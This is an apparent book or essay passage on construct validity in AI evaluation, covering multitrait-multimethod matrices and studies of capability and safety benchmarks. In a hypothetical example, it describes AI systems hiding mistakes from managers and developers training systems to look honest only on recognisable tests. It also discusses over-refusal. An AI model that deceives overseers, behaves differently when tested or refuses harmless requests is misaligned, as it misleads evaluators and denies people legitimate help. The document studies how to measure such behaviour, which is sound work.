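The table gives no reason to prefer either measure, and more rows of the same kind would not help. On the causal account, A is a valid measure of research capacity if capacity causes the number of problems solved, but B is not, because a system's capacity had no effect on the electricity used to train it.

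The difference matters once somebody finds a better training method that raises capacity without extra computation. A then goes up while B stays the same, so anyone relying on B would get no warning. B might have been a perfectly good and cheaper substitute for most practical purposes, but people want a risk indicator largely for when old regularities stop holding.

A defender of networks can answer that this network had too few laws. It should have included the law that better training methods raise capacity at constant computation, which B would fail. That answer is complete in principle, but someone has to think of the missing law, and asking what produces the readings is a good way to do so. Testing the law also requires cases in which capacity and computation do not vary together, whether they arise by chance or an experimenter creates them.

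The causal account gives the condition that A must meet, but no method for showing that A meets it. If the "new" problems had leaked into the training data, A would partly measure memorization, and its designers might not notice.

### Networks for language models

Freiesleben nevertheless thinks the network is the best foundation for testing language models. Freiesleben compares it with the causal account and with the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Kane, in which validation means checking whether evidence supports the conclusions and uses that people base on scores.

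Critics of the causal account say it assumes too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Supporters might appeal to interpretability research, the study of which parts of a model produce its behaviour. Freiesleben replies that the findings so far are too narrow. Researchers have identified mechanisms connected with Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but to establish that reasoning exists inside a model, they would need robust links between internal structures and the whole range of behaviour that people call reasoning.

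The supporter could instead stop talking about capabilities in machines. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, since such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. Or the supporter could identify a capability with the behaviour itself, but would then have to drop the claim that the capability causes the scores. A model's answers on reasoning tasks do not cause its answers on tasks about other people's beliefs, even if the two are correlated.

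The inferential account avoids these commitments, but in Freiesleben's view it offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means in the first place. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network behind them. Freiesleben therefore starts with the network, in a procedure of four steps:

1. Define the construct by its relations. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities above them and a general factor at the top. Reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead.
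2. Build and check a benchmark for each task. One item might ask what follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items should represent the task fairly and be absent from the models' training data, and two independently built benchmarks of the same task should agree.
3. Combine the task scores into a capability score, calculate it for many models, and compare its correlations with the ones the network implies. Reasoning should go with working memory, for example.
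4. Where theory and data conflict, revise the benchmarks or the network and repeat the checks.

Freiesleben accepts that passing all four steps would not prove that a causal structure exists, but argues that such a structure would produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for one. If no such structure exists, agreement still partly supports using the vocabulary of human psychology. This is a reasonable defence of describing today's models in those terms, but weaker support for a warning about later systems, because measure B could pass a correlational check as easily as measure A.

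The worry about inner attributes also applies much more to some AI constructs than to others. It may be unclear whether a model "has" research capacity, but the extent of automation is a fact about who does which work in a company. When people hand over their experiments to AI systems, they log fewer hours on experiments. The causal account therefore seems usable for automation, and the main difficulty is the ordinary one of keeping honest and accurate records.

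Haig would also abandon nomological networks, but would not make Borsboom's definition central. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* separates the validation of tests from the evaluation of scientific theories, and proposes pragmatic theories that researchers judge by how well they explain things. Suppose logged hours fall, the share of spending on equipment rises and output per researcher grows. Automation explains all three. A hiring freeze might explain the first two but would need a further assumption to explain the third, so automation is the better explanation until someone offers a better one.

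This is attractive where laws are scarce, and it fits with keeping the measurement of a construct separate from evidence that the construct leads to an event. But explanatory success can also mislead. Phlogiston theory explained much about burning, even though phlogiston does not exist.

### Valid for which purpose

The causal definition doesn't specify how much of the variation in scores has to come from the attribute. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, considers two extremes. If all variation in the attribute, and nothing else, must affect the scores, then even the best intelligence test is invalid, because motivation and mood also affect the answers. If some effect is enough, the definition counts far too many measures as valid. A survey of leisure travel would be a valid measure of intelligence, because intelligence may slightly raise income, and income pays for holidays.

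Borsboom could accept this result and call the travel survey valid but poor. Larroulet Philippi sees little use in a label that covers such a survey, because researchers call an instrument "valid" to approve it for use. An intermediate threshold for validity doesn't work either, because instruments need different qualities for different purposes.

The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has seventeen questions, some of them about sleep. Under suitable conditions, it can show that depression is more common in one region than in another, but it may be a bad way to test an antidepressant, since a drug that only helped people sleep would improve their scores.

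One might hope to rank instruments by the strength of the causal link and leave purposes out of it. For an instrument that gives a yes or a no, a standard measure of that strength is the probability of a yes when the attribute is present minus the probability of a yes when it is absent. This equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where sensitivity is the share of real cases that get a yes and specificity is the share of non-cases that get a no:

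$$p(E \mid C) - p(E \mid \neg C) = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Here C is the presence of the attribute and E is a positive result. Larroulet Philippi's illustration uses three uninformative instruments, all with a causal strength of zero, but the point also holds for informative ones. For example, two tests might check whether an AI system's research capacity has passed a stated level. The first has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 60 percent, while the second has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 100 percent. Both have a causal strength of .60. The first test catches every system above the level but also flags 40 percent of those below it, which might be acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer inspection. The second raises no false alarms but misses 40 percent of the systems above the level. It would suit a rule that halts a project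 on a positive result, provided that another check catches the systems it misses.

This argument ties validity to a stated use, as the *Standards* do, without denying that causes matter.

### Readings that make up the construct

So far, the construct has always caused the readings, as when anxiety makes people sweat. Psychometricians call such measures reflective. In a formative measure, the readings make up the construct.

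The Apgar score is an example. Shortly after a birth, a doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them to get a total out of 10. The total summarises the baby's condition. It does not make the heart beat faster. Written as equations, the two kinds of measure look like this:

$$\text{reflective: } x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad \text{formative: } \eta = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

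In both equations, η is the construct and each x is a reading. In the reflective equation, λ is the strength of the construct's effect on a reading and ε is error. In the formative equation, each w is the weight the designer gives to a reading.

Investigators can check the reflective equation against the correlations between readings. If the variables are in standard units and the errors are uncorrelated, two readings should correlate at the product of their λs. If the λs are .8 and .7, the correlation should be .56, and a correlation near zero would mean that at least one reading does not reflect the construct as supposed. The formative equation does not predict how the readings correlate. A baby can have a strong heartbeat and poor muscle tone, and the score is useful partly because it records both.

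An AI risk index may well be formative. It might combine research capacity, extent of automation, the share of defects that reviews miss, and the number of subversion incidents. Companies that automate most may also review most carefully, in which case automation and missed defects would be negatively related. This would reflect how companies operate and wouldn't be a fault in the index, because the parts of a formative index don't have to rise and fall together.

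A common check on questionnaires would nevertheless condemn it. Cronbach's alpha estimates how consistently a set of items measures one thing, and for k standardised items with an average correlation of r̄ it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

An index whose four parts have an average correlation of .10 has an alpha of about .31, far below the .70 that researchers often require. Researchers usually respond by deleting the part that agrees least with the rest. In this index, that might be missed defects, the part most directly concerned with oversight, and deleting it would make the index look more consistent. High agreement would not show that the index is valid either, because the four parts might repeat one another.

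A formative index still needs scrutiny. Borsboom prefers to call this indexing rather than measurement, and would ask about validity only for the separate parts, such as whether the count of missed defects responds to the defects that reviewers actually miss. The choice of parts is then a matter of convention and usefulness. Stone (2019), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, distinguishes the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct, which helps here because four accurate parts could still add up to a quantity that nobody has good reason to care about.

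The weights are harder to defend. Doctors can compare Apgar scores with what later happens to babies, and change the scoring if it predicts poorly. Designers of an AI risk index have no such record, and even their decision to add the parts rests on an assumption about how harm happens. If one company scores 9 for capability and 0 for oversight failures, and another scores 5 and 4, both sums are 9. But if harm requires both capability and oversight failures, multiplying would make more sense, and the results would be 0 and 20.

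Many indices combine reflective and formative measures. If three research benchmarks supply the capacity part, they should correlate with one another, because each is supposed to reflect the same capacity. Their average need not correlate with the count of missed defects. The designer has to say which measures should correlate before looking at the data, since otherwise anyone could excuse benchmarks that failed to correlate by calling them formative afterwards.

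## Convergent and discriminant evidence

Scores on three research benchmarks could correlate because they all reflect research capacity, or because the benchmarks all use multiple-choice questions and some AI systems are better than others at multiple-choice questions on any subject. Correlations among the benchmarks can't distinguish these explanations. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that distinguishing them requires measuring at least two constructs, each in at least two ways.

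### A trait and a method in every score

Campbell and Fiske called a construct a "trait" and described every test as a "trait-method unit". An anxiety questionnaire, for example, contains questions about anxiety, but it also has features that a questionnaire on any subject could share, such as a scale of answers from "never" to "always". Some people avoid the ends of any scale, and others agree with whatever they read. These habits produce method variance, which is variation in scores that comes from the way of measuring and not from the construct.

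Psychologists had noticed this in ratings by 1920. Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this was unreasonably high and blamed a halo effect, in which a rater who likes a teacher rates them higher on every trait. But he could use only common sense to judge how high the correlation should have been.

Method variance can also make a nomological network look better supported than it is. Suppose a theory implies that A correlates with B but not with C. If A and B are measured by questionnaire and C by observing behavior, the results may fit the theory only because the same answering habits affect both questionnaires. The prediction that automation reduces logged hours could appear to be confirmed for the same reason if researchers reported both their automation and their hours in one survey. Campbell and Fiske therefore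 wanted evidence about the measures before anyone used them to test a theory.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Giving people the same test twice in an afternoon belongs at the reliability end. Correlating the two halves of a test is slightly closer to validity because the questions differ, and comparing a questionnaire with an observer's notes is much closer. By this standard, agreement between two benchmarks that one team wrote in the same format may be evidence of little more than reliability.

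Agreement between different methods is convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence is also necessary, because a test can fail by correlating too highly with a test of something else. Anyone who proposes a new construct claims that it differs from existing ones. If a test of hacking skill ranks AI systems exactly as a test of general knowledge does, the scores don't support the claim that hacking skill is a separate construct.

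None of this requires a criterion. Campbell later wrote that psychologists can check their tests against "only *other invalid* measures" (quoted in Thompson, 2026, *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*). The hope is that comparing imperfect measures with different faults can reveal the errors in each.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The 1959 article illustrates the procedure with made-up data on three unnamed traits and three unnamed methods. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* presents the same numbers as a hypothetical study of sixth-grade pupils. The traits are self-esteem (A), self-disclosure (B) and locus of control (C), which is how much the pupils think they control what happens to them. The methods are a written test (1), a teacher's rating (2) and a parent's rating (3).

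Measuring three traits by three methods each gives nine measures. The investigator lists the measures down the side and across the top, grouped by method, and enters the correlation for each of the 36 pairs. Any measure correlates perfectly with itself, so the main diagonal shows each measure's reliability instead, in brackets. Bold type marks correlations between different measures of the same trait.

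| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: self-esteem, written test | (.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1: self-disclosure, written test | .51 | (.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1: locus of control, written test | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | | | | |
| A2: self-esteem, teacher | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | | | | |
| B2: self-disclosure, teacher | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | | | | |
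| C2: locus of control, teacher | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) | | | |
| A3: self-esteem, parent | **.56** | .22 | .11 | **.67** | .42 | .33 | (.94) | | |
| B3: self-disclosure, parent | .23 | **.58** | .12 | .43 | **.66** | .34 | .67 | (.92) | |
| C3: locus of control, parent | .11 | .11 | **.45** | .34 | .32 | **.58** | .58 | .60 | (.85) |

The matrix has four kinds of region:

| Region | What the two measures share | Range here |
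|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagonals | Trait and method | .76 to .94 |
| Validity diagonals | Trait only | .45 to .67 |
| Heterotrait-monomethod triangles | Method only | .37 to .68 |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod triangles | Neither | .09 to .43 |

A reliability diagonal and the triangle beside it form a monomethod block, such as the correlations among the teacher's ratings. A validity diagonal and the triangles on either side of it form a heteromethod block, such as the correlations between the teacher's ratings and the written test scores.

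Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first provides convergent evidence and the others provide discriminant evidence.

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. The lowest value here is .45, for locus of control on the written test and in the parent's rating.
2. Each of these correlations should be higher than the values in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. The written test and the teacher's rating of self-esteem correlate .57, and the four values to compare this with are .22, .22, .11 and .09. All nine validity values pass.
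3. A measure should correlate more highly with the same trait measured differently than with other traits measured the same way. The written test of self-esteem passes, with .57 and .56 against .51 and .38. The teacher's rating of self-esteem fails, because it correlates .57 with the written test but .68 with the same teacher's rating of self-disclosure.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Self-esteem and self-disclosure are more closely related to each other than either is to locus of control in every triangle, even though the general level of the correlations varies a lot.

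Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this requirement, weak as it seems. They thought most psychological measures would fail the comparison with correlations between different traits measured the same way.

The table also shows how much a shared method adds to a correlation. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate .51 when both come from the written test, but .22 when self-esteem comes from the written test and self-disclosure from the teacher. The traits are the same in both cases, so if the measures are about equally reliable, the difference reflects the shared method.

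### Social intelligence and school ratings

One of the published cases that Campbell and Fiske re-examined was the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In 1936 Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, compared its subtests with those of a test of mental alertness from the same university. Both tests had a subtest of memory, one of comprehension and one of vocabulary or definition. In the social intelligence test, these covered names and faces, humour, and recognising people's mental states. Campbell and Fiske treated the three kinds of task as three methods. Averaging the correlations they report gives:

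| Pair of subtests | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two social intelligence subtests | .28 |
| One from each test, different kinds of task | .33 |
| One from each test, same kind of task | .42 |
| Two mental alertness subtests | .48 |

The social intelligence subtests correlated with one another slightly less than they did with mental alertness subtests that used a different kind of task. They therefore have nothing in common that they do not also share with mental alertness. This means the .28 in the first row does not support the test, although it could pass for modest support without the second row for comparison.

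The same fifteen correlations give better support to a different set of constructs. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the table so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary became the traits, and social and abstract content became the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary then had some support as distinct traits, although memory did not. Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the investigator wants to measure. For example, a tendency to agree with every statement is a method effect in a test of anxiety but the trait of interest in a study of acquiescence.

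Method variance was the problem in Truman Kelley's 1934 data. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78. The two measures of courtesy correlated only .13, and the highest correlation between two measures of the same trait was .16, for school drive. These four traits were the most valid of the eight Kelley studied.

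The word-association test was very unreliable, which would lower its correlation with anything. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been without random error, by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

For courtesy, the reliabilities were .82 for the ratings and .28 for the association test. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two measures from .13 to about .27, so unreliability explains some of the disagreement but not most of it. The same correction raises the correlation between rated courtesy and rated honesty from .74 to .91, so the children seem to have been reporting largely one general opinion of each classmate.

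### More exact criteria

Investigators originally judged these matrices by eye, and the standards stayed loose. In 1992 Fiske and Campbell complained that journals still accepted matrices with poor convergence or discrimination, perhaps because such matrices were so common (cited in Cuzzocrea and Sawilowsky, 2009, *Robustness to Non-Independence and Power of the I Test for Trend*).

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, judge discriminant validity by the correlation between two measures after correction for measurement error. They use the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Below .8 they see no evidence of a problem. They call the problem marginal from .8 to .9, moderate from .9 to 1, and severe at 1 or above, where the data cannot distinguish the two measures. Kelley's ratings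 of courtesy and honesty would have at least a moderate problem. Rönkkö and Cho based these cutoffs on how researchers had judged past cases, and they expect people to adjust them when theory gives a reason.

Confirmatory factor models, a kind of structural equation model, instead try to divide each score into its parts:

$$x = \lambda T + \gamma M + \varepsilon$$

This adds the method, M, to the equation for a reflective measure. T is the trait, and γ is the strength of the method's effect on the score. In principle, this gives the proportion of variance due to the trait and the proportion due to the method. However, the standard version needs at least three traits and three methods, and *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix* (Kenny, 2012) cites a finding by Marsh and Bailey that it produced improper results, such as negative variances, 77 percent of the time. Experts still disagree about which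 version to use. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns to the 1959 requirements, but applies them to correlations corrected for measurement error and tests each comparison for significance.

Schimmack illustrates the value of this extra precision with ratings by mothers, fathers and teachers of whether children listen and whether they are organised, two items from a checklist for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Different raters' answers to the same item correlated .42 on average, which looks like reasonable convergence. But one rater's answer on listening correlated almost as highly, .40 on average, with another rater's answer on being organised. A structural equation model estimated the correlation between the two underlying traits at .99, so the raters agreed about something, but not about two separate symptoms.

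### An invented example with AI systems

Suppose an investigator uses two methods to measure two constructs, willingness to deceive and hacking skill, in forty AI systems (all numbers in this example are invented). The first method is multiple-choice questions, such as whether the system would tell a customer about a fault, or which of four commands would exploit a security flaw. The second is agent tasks, in which the system acts on its own over many steps. It might work in a simulated office where it could hide a mistake from its manager, or try to break into a practice server.

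| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Deception: questions and agent tasks | .50 |
| Hacking: questions and agent tasks | .60 |
| Questions: deception and hacking | .30 |
| Agent tasks: deception and hacking | .35 |
| Deception questions and hacking tasks | .15 |
| Hacking questions and deception tasks | .20 |

Now change one number. Let the correlation between the two kinds of agent task be .70 instead of .35.

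| Requirement | Verdict with .35 | Verdict with .70 |
|---|---|---|
| The two measures of each construct agree | Met: .50 and .60 | Met: no change |
| They agree more than measures that share neither construct nor method | Met: .50 and .60 against .15 and .20 | Met: no change |
| They agree more than measures that share only a method | Met: .50 and .60 against .30 and .35 | Failed: .70 is higher than both |
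| The constructs relate in the same pattern throughout | Met, but barely tested | Met, but barely tested |

Two constructs have only one relation between them, so the "pattern" is just that their correlation is positive everywhere. A serious study would need at least a third construct.

The convergent evidence is as good as before, but the agent tasks no longer separate deception from hacking. This seems more likely to be because both tasks depend on something else, such as the ability to carry out a long series of steps without losing track, than because deceptive systems are better hackers. If deceptive systems were better hackers, the correlations between deception measured one way and hacking measured the other way should probably be higher too, but they are still .15 and .20. A system needs to keep track of many steps both to break into a server and to keep a cover story consistent.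 If scores on the deception tasks then rose from one generation of systems to the next, the systems might be better at finishing tasks but no more willing to deceive. This could still be worrying, but it would call for a different response.

Forty systems are also too few to give much confidence in either conclusion. With that sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of .50 runs from about .22 to .70, so even in the original version, the true correlation between the deception measures may be no higher than that between the two kinds of agent task.

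If the two deception measures had not agreed at all, there would be three possible explanations, according to Campbell and Fiske: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. A system's answers about deception might have little to do with its conduct at work, just as people's stated principles sometimes don't predict what they do. Two methods are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a third, such as records of how the systems behave with real customers, could help.

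Discriminant evidence is never complete, because it covers only the alternatives included in the study. Campbell and Fiske write that social poise is probably easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but should also be distinguished from leadership. Similarly, distinguishing hacking skill from willingness to deceive does not show whether the hacking test measures more than general programming ability.

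### Independence between methods

The convergent evidence is only as good as the independence of the methods. In the factor model, if traits are unrelated to methods, two measures of the same trait will correlate at

$$r = \lambda_1\lambda_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_2\,r_M$$

where r_M is the correlation between the two methods. Suppose both λs are .5, both γs are .7 and the methods correlate .8. The measures will correlate .25 + .39 = .64, which looks impressive although most of it comes from the methods. With independent methods the correlation would be .25.

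The rest of the matrix can reveal this kind of overlap. In the example, measures of two unrelated traits would correlate .39 across these methods instead of zero. The same thing happens in the table of pupils. Teachers and parents agree on the same trait at .64 on average, compared with .53 for teachers and the written test, but their ratings of different traits also correlate .36 on average, compared with .14. Sharing a trait therefore raises the correlation by only .27 for teachers and parents, compared with .39 for teachers and the written test, so teachers and parents provide weaker evidence despite their higher agreement.

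A shared grader is a common source of overlap between measures. In a study by Edgar Borgatta that Campbell and Fiske discuss, the same observers rated 125 people's popularity in a group discussion and again in role play. The two sets of ratings correlated .66 with each other, but only .25 and .24 with how often the other participants chose someone as a friend. The observers were fairly consistent, but they may have been rating something other than popularity. In AI evaluation, the grader is often another language model. If one model grades both a system's answers about deception and the transcripts of its agent tasks, a bias toward confident writing could affect both scores. It would be better to have a program score one of them against a fixed record, for example by checking whether the system's report to its manager includes the mistake in the simulated office.

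Shared items have a similar effect. In one personality inventory in the 1959 article, which counted some answers towards several scales, two scales correlated .90, about as high as their reliabilities. When people rated themselves on the same two traits, the ratings correlated .47. Campbell and Fiske thought that the shared items must have contributed to the higher correlation, and recommended using each item in only one scale. AI benchmarks that draw on the same pool of questions likewise need to avoid sharing items, even reworded ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that existing benchmarks rarely come in the combinations of construct and method that the matrix needs. Investigators therefore usually have to look for shared features after the fact.

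Systems from one company often have similar training, so thirty systems from five companies do not provide thirty independent observations. A company that knows both tests can also train its systems on practice versions of them, and the scores will then improve together whether or not the construct has changed.

The matrix can reveal shared influences that affect several traits, but it cannot distinguish a shared error confined to one trait from the trait itself. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* (2026), three language models rated 1,626 occupations on six kinds of vocational interest. Ratings of the same interest by different models correlated .95 on average, while correlations between ratings of different interests averaged close to zero, even within a single model. The matrix therefore shows strong convergence and no obvious method variance. But the models had partly overlapping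 training data and worked from the same prompt, so the study treats the result as agreement between models and not as accuracy. If all three had learned from the same texts to overrate how much nursing involves persuading people, this error would increase their agreement about persuasion without raising the correlations between different interests.

The invented deception measures could fail in this way. If a developer trained its systems to behave honestly in anything that looked like a test, the multiple-choice questions and the agent tasks would both show less deception. Their results would agree with each other, and hacking scores would not change. Finding the error would require a measure that the developer had not seen and that the systems could not recognise as a test.

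## Whether measures of AI capability and safety agree as they should

Most articles that introduce an AI benchmark do not compare it with existing tests of similar things. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences, searched titles and abstracts, and used a language model to discard off-topic papers. Twenty-nine experts then read the rest and recorded what each contained.

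| What the article contained | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models | 16.0% |

The standard of evidence was low, because authors only had to suggest that their design came closer to what users want. The reviewers also judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

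### Fifty-three models on forty-eight benchmarks

Desai and colleagues made the missing comparisons by running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. Benchmark developers use inconsistent terms for what they measure, so the researchers gave similar benchmarks a shared label. For instance, they labeled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety" dataset as tests of safety detection.

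They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best models barely outscored the median one and four because scores depended on whether a model answered in the expected format. The instructions for one of these last four were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

Existing benchmarks rarely fit a full multitrait-multimethod matrix, so Desai and colleagues adapted three of its checks. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they computed a Spearman correlation, which uses the models' ranks instead of their scores. They then compared the correlations for pairs that shared a label with those for pairs that did not.

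Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less, with an average correlation .29 lower. Among tests of refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A model that ranked well on one bias benchmark might rank badly on another. This could mean that some of the tests are poor, or that "bias" covers several different things.

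The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as strongly as they did with one another. Summarization was distinct, but among the other capability labels, tests with different labels correlated as strongly, on average, as tests with the same label.

Rankings hide which questions a model got right, so the researchers also compared answers to individual questions on 37 benchmarks. They used a standard model from psychometrics in which each test-taker has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b:

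$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A language model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73 percent chance if its ability is one point higher. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and fitted the equation to the rest twice, once giving each language model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict the hidden answers better.

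The researchers measured prediction by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score .5. The gains from using separate abilities were:

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | .012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | .032 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | .016 |
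| Two knowledge benchmarks | .002 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | .011 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | .021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | .010 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | .062 |

Modeling two benchmarks as measuring separate abilities helped less when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge than when both tested reasoning. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct constructs and the benchmarks measured them well, it should have helped more for the mixed pair.

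Refusal and over-refusal did separate clearly. Refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests check whether it also turns down harmless ones. The average correlation between them was −.42, with both scored so that higher is better. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect refusal score and the worst possible over-refusal score. Researchers designed over-refusal tests to catch this behavior, so the discriminant evidence comes from a specific idea about how a model could earn a good refusal score for the wrong reason.

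### Formats and labels

The format in which a benchmark collects and grades answers also affected which benchmarks agreed. Desai and colleagues distinguished multiple-choice questions, free answers that a program matches against a key, and free answers that another language model grades. They estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient for format was .275, about twice the .138 for concept. When they used only two formats, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to .526 and the one for concept fell to about zero.

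This is good evidence of method variance, but the exact numbers should be treated with some caution because format and concept largely overlapped. The comparison covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and language models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others. The one refusal benchmark they didn't grade was multiple-choice, and it grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests.

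The bias benchmarks show a similar effect. Gender and race scores from the same test correlated more highly than gender scores from two different tests, by .72 on average. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as distinct constructs, the two gender scores should have agreed more.

BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, is meant to measure bias but may mostly measure reasoning. One item says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong, with "not answerable" as the correct choice. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of .15 (95 percent confidence interval .07 to .23). BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet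 4.6. A company that improved its model's reasoning could see BBQ accuracy rise and conclude that the model had become less biased.

If refusals are scored as wrong answers, a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer. Desai and colleagues scored refusals this way on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions. The difference matters for risk because someone who found a way around the refusals would still have access to the knowledge.

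### When the task changes

A measure's relations with other variables can also depend on the task. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews attempts to measure the personality of language models with questionnaires written for people. Some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. In an experiment by Zou and colleagues, people worked through tasks with chatbots and then described the chatbots' personalities. The chatbots' own questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with users' descriptions, except on agreeableness.

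The expected relation can also reverse. Zakazov and colleagues simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority tells a participant to give a learner electric shocks. Models instructed to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality instructions. Lin treats this as an inversion of the expected network. However, an agreeable participant might want to please the experimenter or to spare the learner, so the result may partly reflect ambiguity in the construct of agreeableness.

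Other studies found the expected relation between models' test scores and the text they wrote. Jiang and colleagues assigned personalities to models and had them write stories. The models' questionnaire scores matched the assigned personalities and correlated, to varying degrees, with the traits that human readers perceived in the stories. Ma and colleagues replaced the questionnaire with an indirect test of how positively models respond to 5,000 neutral words, and the scores correlated above .85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. A questionnaire on willingness to deceive might therefore predict some kinds of behaviour, but an investigator would have to check this for the kind of task that people worry about.

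### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call the dimension behind much of this correlation the general factor. Researchers often estimate it as the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation in those scores as possible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores.

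The share is usually larger among language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) tested 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75 percent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. These results give some support for merging many benchmarks into a single number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

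A general factor need not be a single capacity inside the test-taker. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, argued that tests correlate because each draws on many small skills, some of which they share. Others have proposed that different abilities help one another develop. Among language models, the factor may partly reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) concluded that the dominant factor in one large set of scores was mostly a proxy for size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from .64 to .48.

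If most capability tests share a factor, safety tests may share it too. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used the weighted sum described above to give 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks. The score accounted for 71 percent of the variation in benchmark results. They then correlated it with the models' ranks on safety benchmarks, which were scored so that higher always meant safer.

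| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising ordinary moral norms) | .82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | .81 |
| BBQ, when the passage gives enough information to answer | .77 |
| BBQ, when it does not | −.37 |
| Sycophancy (not just repeating the user's opinion) | −.67 |
| WMDP, biological weapons (lacking dangerous knowledge) | −.88 |

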